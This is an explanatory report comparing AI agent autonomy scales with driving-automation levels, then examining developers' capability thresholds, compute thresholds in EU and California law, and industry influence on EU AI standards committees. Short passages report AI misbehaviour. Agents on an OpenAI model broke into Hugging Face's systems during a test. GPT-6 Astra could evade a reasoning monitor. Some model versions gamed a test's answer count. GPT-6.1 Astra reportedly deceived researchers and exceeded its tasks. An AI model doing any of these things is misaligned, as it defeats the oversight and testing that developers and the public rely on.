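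A user who switches off approvals but keeps watching is also hard to place in Feng and colleagues' scheme. They no longer approve actions but can still interrupt and redirect the agent, which an observer in that scheme cannot do.

### A team of agents

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another agent. An agent that acts only on command is therefore at the lowest level, even if another agent gives all the commands. A company could build a team of agents in which almost all are at that level, even though no person takes part after the first request.

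Anthropic found a practical version of this problem in Claude Code. When a lead agent passes work to a subagent, the classifier monitoring the subagent treats the lead agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a task that no person requested would look fully authorised. Anthropic addresses this by checking the instruction when the lead agent hands it over and reviewing the subagent's actions before it returns its results.

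A team of agents can have an unstable autonomy level, as two applications graded by Cihon and colleagues show. Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama each include one agent that involves a person, while the agents that carry out the work run without human involvement. They gave Dream Team the highest autonomy grade for human involvement and GraphRAG_Ollama the lowest. The person may have provided the main input in one and only a fallback in the other, but a buyer who saw only the grades would not guess that the two designs were so similar.

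*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It defines six levels, from answering a prompt to running as a swarm of agents, by the rights a system exercises without a person involved at the moment of action. The right to use tools begins at the third level, the right to act at the fourth and the right to delegate at the fifth. Because delegation counts as autonomy, a system can't appear less autonomous by delegating. But a system's level is still a poor guide to the workload of the person in charge. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, points out that a single scale can't place someone who runs many agents at once. Approving the actions of 50 agents is much harder than approving the actions of one.

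### How far the comparison with driving holds

The comparison with driving holds best for attention, since the testers in Anthropic's study became less watchful as they saw more harmless requests, as drivers do when they supervise a reliable car. The comparison also applies to responsibility. A Level 2 driver and an approver are both left with the part of the job that the designers did not automate, and both are easy to blame when they do it badly.

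The biggest difference between cars and agents is how long they can wait for a human. A car approaching a stopped lorry can't wait for its driver to finish reading a message, but an agent that needs approval to send a payment can usually wait until morning. Its fallback can be to stop, which requires no spare brakes or empty shoulder. If the agent does stop, as Yue's did not, a safe approver level is much easier to build for agents than a safe Level 3 is for cars.

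People can also undo many of an agent's actions. Anthropic used Claude to estimate that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Claude worked from records that often don't show what happened afterwards. Even if the 0.8% estimate is right, about 8,000 of the roughly one million actions in the sample were irreversible.

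*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts Feng and colleagues' levels for regulated industries, treats human approval and reversibility separately because approving an action does not make it easier to undo. The autonomy level determines only whether a person must approve an action, since reversibility depends on the action itself. A developer could use this distinction to request approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Users would then see fewer requests and might read them more carefully.

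Agents' tasks also vary far more than driving does. Every J3016 level describes the same activity, so a reader who knows a car's level and operating conditions knows roughly what the car does. An agent at Reavis's Level 3 might rename files or transfer money, and he warns that autonomy alone does not determine the risk. People do not necessarily supervise complex tasks more closely, either. On Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. A buyer therefore learns little from an agent's level without a list of the actions it covers.

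## Capability thresholds set by AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. An AI developer usually writes its own definitions of capability levels, then runs the tests and decides what the results mean, whereas a carmaker picks its car's automation level from definitions that a committee wrote.

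Anthropic published the first policy setting capability thresholds in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

### From a danger to a safeguard

Each framework connects a danger to a threshold, a test, and the safeguards that become due once a model crosses the threshold.

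The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biological weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole process on laboratory equipment without human intervention.

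Nobody can ask novices to build a weapon as a test, so OpenAI uses substitutes. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 156 questions about laboratory procedures that went wrong. The pass mark is 36.4%, which roughly the top fifth of 12 specialists reached. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 48%.

OpenAI must have safeguards against severe harm before it releases a model that reaches its High capability threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, because the model could do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it.

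A company still has choices after it sets the definition and the pass mark. On another biology test, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% pass mark, but it refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, reasoning that the model might have known the answer, which raised the score to 90%. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could have reported the 63%.

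OpenAI rated Astra High in biology but not Critical. It based its decision against a Critical rating on four tests of whether the model could predict the results of unpublished or specialised experiments.

| What the model had to predict | Mark for Critical | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package their DNA | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How mutations change the working of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
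| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI describes these marks as preliminary, and consulted 14 outside experts on three of them. It had also just replaced two older tests. Astra failed those too, scoring 0% against a mark of 30% on the first and 11% against 90% on the second, so the replacement did not change the result, although replacing tests is an easy way to move a threshold out of a model's reach. OpenAI also had good reason to drop the first test, because some versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a software setting.

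### Who decides

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The company, with an internal Safety Advisory Group approving the analysis behind them | The company | The company |
| Who judges that a model has crossed one | The chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal safety and responsibility councils |
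| Who may change the text | The chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice | The board, after consulting a trust whose members hold no shares | The company |

OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group and can decide without it. A board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic's arrangement is somewhat more independent because the trust can appoint board members, though it advises on changes to the policy without voting on them.

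Outsiders have a role in testing, but none of the following arrangements gives them the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI commits to using outside evaluators when it judges that a release needs them and good ones are available. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review of the company's risk reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that the company began letting four organisations assess its safeguards from inside the company in November 2026.

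### Revisions from 2023 to 2026

A developer can also change the framework. The table lists the revisions that most loosened or tightened a threshold or its safeguards.

| Date and company | Change | Stated reason | Competitive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Looser: full assessments every six months, not three | The shorter interval forced staff to run tests before they had improved them | A month after OpenAI released its first reasoning model |
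| April 2025, OpenAI | Looser: dropped persuasion as a tracked danger and added a clause on rivals. Tighter: added safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's wishes | Persuasion needs society-wide solutions and does not fit the definition of severe harm | A day before OpenAI released its o3 model |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Looser: a security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Narrower scope for the standard | Eight days before the first model that had to meet it |
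| September 2025, Google DeepMind | Tighter: added harmful manipulation, and safety reviews for some large internal uses | Better understanding of the risks | Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Looser: dropped the promise to hold back a model whatever rivals do. Tighter: regular risk reports, some with external review | Stopping alone would not make the world safer | Rivals were releasing models of similar ability |
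| August 2026, OpenAI | Tighter: stricter isolation and wider monitoring during development | A security breach by one of its models, and signs that another might be Critical | Anthropic's Mythos was already in restricted release |

In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed the security standard just before it first applied, when the company knew what full compliance would involve. The timing is suggestive, but a company learns most about a requirement when it tries to meet it, so an honest correction would often come at the same time as a convenient one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI revised its framework after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI's head of preparedness answered that automation had helped the company strike a good balance.

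The April 2025 revision also changed what a High rating meant. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with its safeguards switched on, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. OpenAI reasonably called this way of measuring safeguards flawed, since a model that refuses every dangerous question gets a low score even if a determined user can still get the answers. The new text requires the company to assess each safeguard and conclude that together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a better test but a less definite one. OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no part in its decisions.

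### The clause on rivals

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework is the best evidence that competition shaped the text. Under this section, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

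The clause has a sensible basis, since blocking instructions for a cyberattack in ChatGPT protects few people if a free model already gives them to anyone. Anthropic had written a similar exception into its policy in October 2024. Google DeepMind likewise said in the February 2025 version of its policy that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

But the last condition protects less than it seems to. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a careful developer's safeguards score 10 and a careless rival's score 3. The careful developer could drop to 4 and still be more protective than its rival. If every other developer had the same clause, each could do the same, and one careless company would have lowered the standard for the whole industry. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and the developer that wants the change assesses that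 risk itself.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it explained its decisions on Astra in August and September 2026. That counts in its favour, since it was competing hard with Anthropic at the time.

### Anthropic drops its promise to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains that declaring it unsafe to train a model with a certain ability until certain protections exist is meant to give a company's staff an urgent reason to build them. This works only while staff believe the company would really stop.

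In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The company still promised to delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

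*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

Anthropic might have broken its old promise anyway, in which case the public lost little protection. But outsiders could have accused the company of breaking that promise. It is much harder to hold Anthropic to a commitment that depends on whether it thinks it is ahead, because few people outside the company can tell.

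### What OpenAI did at "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra under its capability thresholds. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a goal.

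The 2025 framework told OpenAI what to do in that case, at least in outline.

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| "Halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls, and let other work continue |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a firm promise) | Announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework |
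| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring |
| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Judged them sufficient on 1 September and began the release on 3 September |

OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks, but mainly because of a security breach. During a test of hacking skills, agents running on a different OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause, which applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

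Whether this counted as halting development depends on how one reads the framework. On a generous reading, OpenAI specified new safeguards in August and allowed only work that met them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same post, so OpenAI never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards.

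A stricter reader would object that OpenAI controlled when the rating was made. The 2025 framework describes security controls and other safeguards for High models only, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical standard before it released Astra. OpenAI described the new safeguards in detail, but outsiders had nothing to compare them with. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

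The threshold did change some decisions, however. On 7 August OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools because the model might be Critical. Such monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing required for the activity it covered. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Even so, OpenAI began releasing Astra only 27 days after its first warning.

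OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is open to question. They included software that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in that reasoning, and could sometimes evade the software when testers told it to. It added that Astra was also less likely to break safety restrictions. If so, there would be fewer violations to detect, but the software would be less reliable at detecting them.

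### Was the rating accurate?

If developers rate their models low to avoid requirements, OpenAI had a good opportunity to do so with Astra. The outside testing company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for the previous model. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, OpenAI could have cited these last two results to argue for a High rating.

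It gave more weight to its own experts' tests. Without their advice, Astra broke into a widely used browser in 29 hours, though the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets modelled on software in the company's internal systems, while its predecessor broke into one. The essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* disputes several of OpenAI's claims about the model's alignment but largely accepts the rating.

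OpenAI rated its product honestly when it could have defended a lower rating. But its incentives were mixed, because a "Critical" rating also signals to customers that the model is exceptionally powerful, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was trying to regain the initiative from Anthropic. The rating would have cost OpenAI more if it had kept the model off the market for a year.

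### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as a major improvement at working without human help. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

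OpenAI gave up a planned release while competing for customers, although no law forced it to. This is strong evidence that a developer's safety tests can stop a product.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is weaker evidence for capability thresholds, because OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for what a model can do in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, but none for how often it lies. OpenAI treats alignment as one of several safeguards that can make a capable model acceptable, and it published no alignment standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had to meet. The company could have lowered its standard without revising any public document, and nobody outside the company would have known.

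### When a definition is worth billions

The clearest case of a capability class with financial consequences is artificial general intelligence (AGI) in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its largest early investor. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested in 2019, its licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been achieved.

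OpenAI therefore had a reason to announce AGI early, the opposite of its incentive with a safety threshold. News outlets reported that OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. If those payments ended when OpenAI reached AGI, reaching it one year earlier would have saved the company about $8 billion, assuming revenue of $40 billion a year.

The companies changed the terms three times:

- **2023:** According to a December 2024 report in *The Information*, they agreed to treat AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive. This turned a question about intelligence into one that accountants could at least estimate.
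- **October 2025:** An independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 whether or not that happened, but its share of revenue would still end when the panel agreed.
- **April 2026:** The companies made the payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress. They now run until 2030, up to a maximum total.

As a result, whether OpenAI has achieved AGI no longer determines what it pays Microsoft. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as meaningfully approximating AGI when it released the model in September 2026, Semafor reported. Under the 2019 terms, such a statement could have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

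Both parties to this contract had lawyers, access to information and a lot to lose from a vague definition. They replaced OpenAI's judgement with a number, added an outside panel, and then stopped using the definition to set payments. The people a safety threshold is meant to protect take no part in a similar negotiation and have to rely on legislators.

### Thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used computing power as a proxy for capability because developers can calculate it before training starts. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is six times its number of parameters (adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data.

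The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold and adjust the threshold itself.

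California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A startup with billions from investors but few sales could train an equally powerful model and would avoid these heavier duties.

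SB 53 lets a company write its own promises, then makes them enforceable. It also sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets such laws (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework still sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI may keep two documents simply to stay organized, but California could find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary one, such as a halt at the Critical level.

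### Lobbying over the numbers

There is good evidence that developers lobbied on these laws, but less evidence that they chose the thresholds. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3, then its main model, was not a high-risk system by itself, according to documents that *Time* obtained. The final Act did not automatically class general-purpose models as high-risk. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, after lobbying by European developers including Mistral. The compromise put light duties on most models and heavier ones on those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a level that very few models had reached.

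An earlier California bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required safety precautions before training and made developers liable for some disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a test based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

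A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 figure and dropped the liability provisions. Anthropic supported it. OpenAI had asked the state to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead. The companies' wishes are well documented, a workable alternative existed, and the law that passed was weaker. It is less certain that the companies caused this, since academics and smaller firms had also criticised SB 1047. The 10^26 figure came from a 2023 order by President Biden, and the revenue test mostly helps small developers rather than the companies with the most lobbyists.

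### Do developers stay just below the line?

If a planned model would slightly exceed a computing threshold, its developer could easily stay below it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^25 operations. Cutting the training data by 6%, to 16 trillion tokens, would reduce this to 9.6 × 10^24, just under the European threshold of 10^25, and would probably have little effect on what the model can do.

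The largest developers have not stayed below the threshold of 10^25 operations, evidently because they valued better models more than avoiding the paperwork. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, nearly four times the threshold. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25, and it estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had passed 10^26.

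Some strong models fell below the threshold in European law. DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese developer in December 2024, activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations. That is only a third of the threshold, so DeepSeek was probably not trying to stay just under it. A limited supply of chips explains the model's efficiency better than European law does.

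A cluster of models just under 10^25, with a gap just above, would be better evidence of avoidance, especially if it appeared only after the law passed. Current data could easily miss such a cluster, because many developers no longer publish how much computing they use and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Companies have repeatedly rated their models above a capability threshold when doing so meant adding safeguards but not stopping. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without being sure the model needed them. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and treated Astra as Critical seven months later.

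In the AI self-improvement category, OpenAI defines High as having the same effect as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days, yet the company rated it below High. OpenAI had little incentive to keep Astra below that threshold, because High in this category requires only security controls that Astra already needed for its cyber abilities. The incentive would be much stronger at the next threshold, Critical, which a model reaches if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI's framework again calls for a halt at that level until the company has specified suitable safeguards, so OpenAI would have to decide whether to stop using the system that gave it the greatest advantage over its rivals.

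## Who sits on AI standards committees, and the rules meant to balance them

The AI Act itself sets its computing threshold, so anyone can read the threshold and lobby over it. The EU has left the details of many of the Act's other technical requirements to a standards committee that does not publish its members' names or employers.

### How a European standard gains legal force

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or how to run a power grid. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must manage its risks, train it on suitable data and make sure people can oversee it. But the Act requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable" and does not specify how much bias or error that allows.

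In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed standards for AI. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume its system meets the matching legal requirement. J3016 gives a carmaker no such presumption in a US court. In the EU, most providers of high-risk systems also check their own compliance.

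Some of the missing details are value judgements. *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma raised by legal commentators, in which the committee can either decide such questions itself, arguably without a mandate, or seek a consensus that may not exist.

The work is also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing updated in October 2026, lists two missed deadlines, in April and August 2025. The first finished standard, EN 18286, covers a provider's quality management system, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. No other standard had reached that stage by then. In May 2026, JTC 21 sent out two drafts for comment, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, which is part of a standard on trustworthiness. The second is due for publication in May 2027.

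The EU has postponed the law's high-risk duties, citing the missing standards as one reason. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU mostly gave itself more time.

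A company that wanted the duties postponed therefore had a reason to prolong the committee's arguments. Some participants suspect that large companies did this, but nobody has documented it.

### Who is on the committee

The most detailed count is in *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they worked on JTC 21, or whom others described as members, and found 143.

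| Whom they represented | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's 55% figure combines companies and consultancies. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four current Microsoft employees and four from IBM.

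These figures rest on 143 people's own claims to be members, not on a membership list, and the group could not confirm every claim. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people really were members, companies and consultancies could have made up anywhere from 39% to 68% of the experts, depending on who the other 57 were. The true share may be lower than 55%, because a consultant who sells advice on standards has more reason to advertise membership on LinkedIn than a civil servant does, though the group sees no reason to expect a bias in who reports being a member.

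JTC 21 ran its own survey in March 2025. In its reply to an official inquiry in February 2026, the European Commission said the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, the Commission had told the campaigners that industry was still the majority. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many members answered or who counted as independent.

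Both counts could be right. In the campaigners' sample, companies were a majority only when counted together with consultancies. A self-employed consultant with a technology company as a client might reasonably tick "independent" in a survey, and JTC 21's rules do not require consultants to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

Academics who want a better count also have no public list to work from. For ISO, Corporate Europe Observatory had to go back to a 2004 study, which found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%.

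Membership also does not guarantee influence. An officer on one national AI committee said about twenty people actually followed the work and at most five wrote the text. The national bodies hold the votes, and a multinational can join several of them through its local offices. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society, and 30 of the Dutch committee's 52 members came from industry.

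A head of delegation has to present the position agreed in their own country, which limits what their employer can gain from the post. It is less clear what limits the experts in the working groups. One expert told the campaigners that colleagues from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. That anecdote is anonymous, but a named participant from a consumer organisation described much the same thing.

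### The international committee and a failed transfer

SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC committee, is the international counterpart of JTC 21. In January 2025, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. Its texts matter in Europe because more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones.

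SC 42's standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. A Microsoft employee edited it and then became JTC 21's editor on the same subject. According to an expert who served on both committees, large American companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard under the AI Act.

The main difficulty was that "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, whereas in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's meaning, a company could weigh the harm to a rejected job applicant against its own profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

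The companies apparently wanted a particular text, but an alternative existed and they failed to get their choice. The argument still delayed the work by more than a year. The episode also suggests that an outside reviewer with the power to refuse a standard can matter more than the balance of the committee, since nobody had challenged the definition at SC 42, which had no such reviewer.

The United States has chosen a more industry-led approach for AI agents. In February 2026 its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, under which industry is to lead the writing of standards. NIST does research on security and identity and supports American participation in international bodies. It has also invited public comments on agent security, but the invitation does not oblige private committees to act on them.

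### The exemption for "not really high-risk" systems

The AI Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as recruitment. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. A program that converts job applications into a common format could qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, such as a program that scores applicants.

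The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. The rule changed several times:

| Date and text | Which listed systems escape | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021, Commission's proposal | None | Not applicable |
| December 2022, Council's position | Those whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision | No prior check |
| June 2023, Parliament's position | Those without a significant risk | The provider notifies an authority, which has three months to object |
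| 2024, final Act | Those without a significant risk that meet one of four conditions, unless they profile people | The provider documents its reasons and registers the system |
| November 2025, Commission's proposed amendment | The same | The provider documents its reasons but no longer registers |
| 2026, adopted amendment | The same | Registration stays |

Technology trade associations had complained since 2021 that the high-risk list was too broad. More than 100 civil society organisations called the exemption a loophole in 2023 and blamed industry lobbying. The Parliament's lawyers warned that the exemption would leave companies too much freedom to classify their own systems.

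The record therefore shows what the companies wanted, as well as a stricter alternative. But national governments, meeting in the Council, were the first to write an exemption into the text. They had a reasonable motive, since under the 2021 proposal a program that sorted applications into folders could have been subject to the same requirements as one that rejected applicants. The evidence of industry influence is stronger here than for J3016, but it isn't enough to prove that the exemption depended on that influence.

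Article 6(3) sets a stricter rule for self-classification than SAE's design-intent rule, which requires no written record. Under Article 6(3), a provider must record its reasoning before the system goes on sale and show it to an authority on request. The authority can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Registration makes these powers usable by letting authorities know which systems exist.

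### Limits on any one group's share

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits US standards bodies and expects their committees to be balanced. Its usual test is that no single interest category makes up more than a third of the voting members for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard.

JTC 21 is not subject to this rule. If it were, and companies and consultancies counted as one category, 46 of the 78 people from that category in the campaigners' sample would have to leave, or 91 people from other groups would have to join. The obvious objection is that the committee would lose people who know how AI systems work, or spend years looking for enough outsiders with the time to replace them.

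The cap would probably require less in practice, because ANSI's categories usually separate producers from users. Microsoft would count as a producer and a bank that buys AI as a user. Both might prefer a weak standard on bias, so a committee could meet the cap with almost no one representing the people whose loan applications the bank's AI rejects.

Caps on any one bloc's share of committee seats stop it from winning a committee vote alone, but there is little direct evidence that they produce better standards. They do not affect who drafts the text, and they would not have stopped Allied Tube, which packed the general meeting instead of the expert panel.

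### Naming employers and clients

CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct bars participants from revealing who said what, or who they work for, without consent. The European Commission has seven officials registered as observers, but even it can see only which national body appointed each expert.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted standards committees to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which publish their members' names and bar conflicts of interest. The Commission refused, arguing that a ban on conflicts would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument against excluding companies, but it doesn't apply to publishing their names. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how it would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

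The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

Disclosing members' employers would take little effort and would at least settle how many members work for industry, but it wouldn't prevent influence by itself. In the Hydrolevel case, John James hid his part in the letter but not who employed him. A useful rule would therefore require disclosing who proposed each change as well as who employs each member. Such a rule might make some experts speak less frankly, especially if they disagree with their employer.

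### Comments and votes

European standards normally go through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and then a formal vote. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the formal vote when the enquiry goes well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry will then go into the next version of the standard.

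CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary, and providers do need standards before the duties begin. But it weakens the enquiry as a check on serious flaws. If a patients' group points one out, the national bodies can still approve the draft, and companies may then rely on the flawed version until the committee finishes a new one. The Commission would have to catch the flaw in its review.

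A second vote would not guarantee a better text, since the plastic conduit proposal lost in an open vote. Comments are probably more valuable if the committee has to publish them with its answers, because a regulator or a court can then see which objections the committee knew about. JTC 21's working documents are confidential, and the Commission has said it must refuse requests for preparatory material because releasing it would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

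### Paid places for civil society

The EU funds four organisations to represent groups that would otherwise struggle to take part. The amounts are yearly averages for all their standards work, of which AI is only one part:

| Organisation | Represents | EU funding |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
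| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 |

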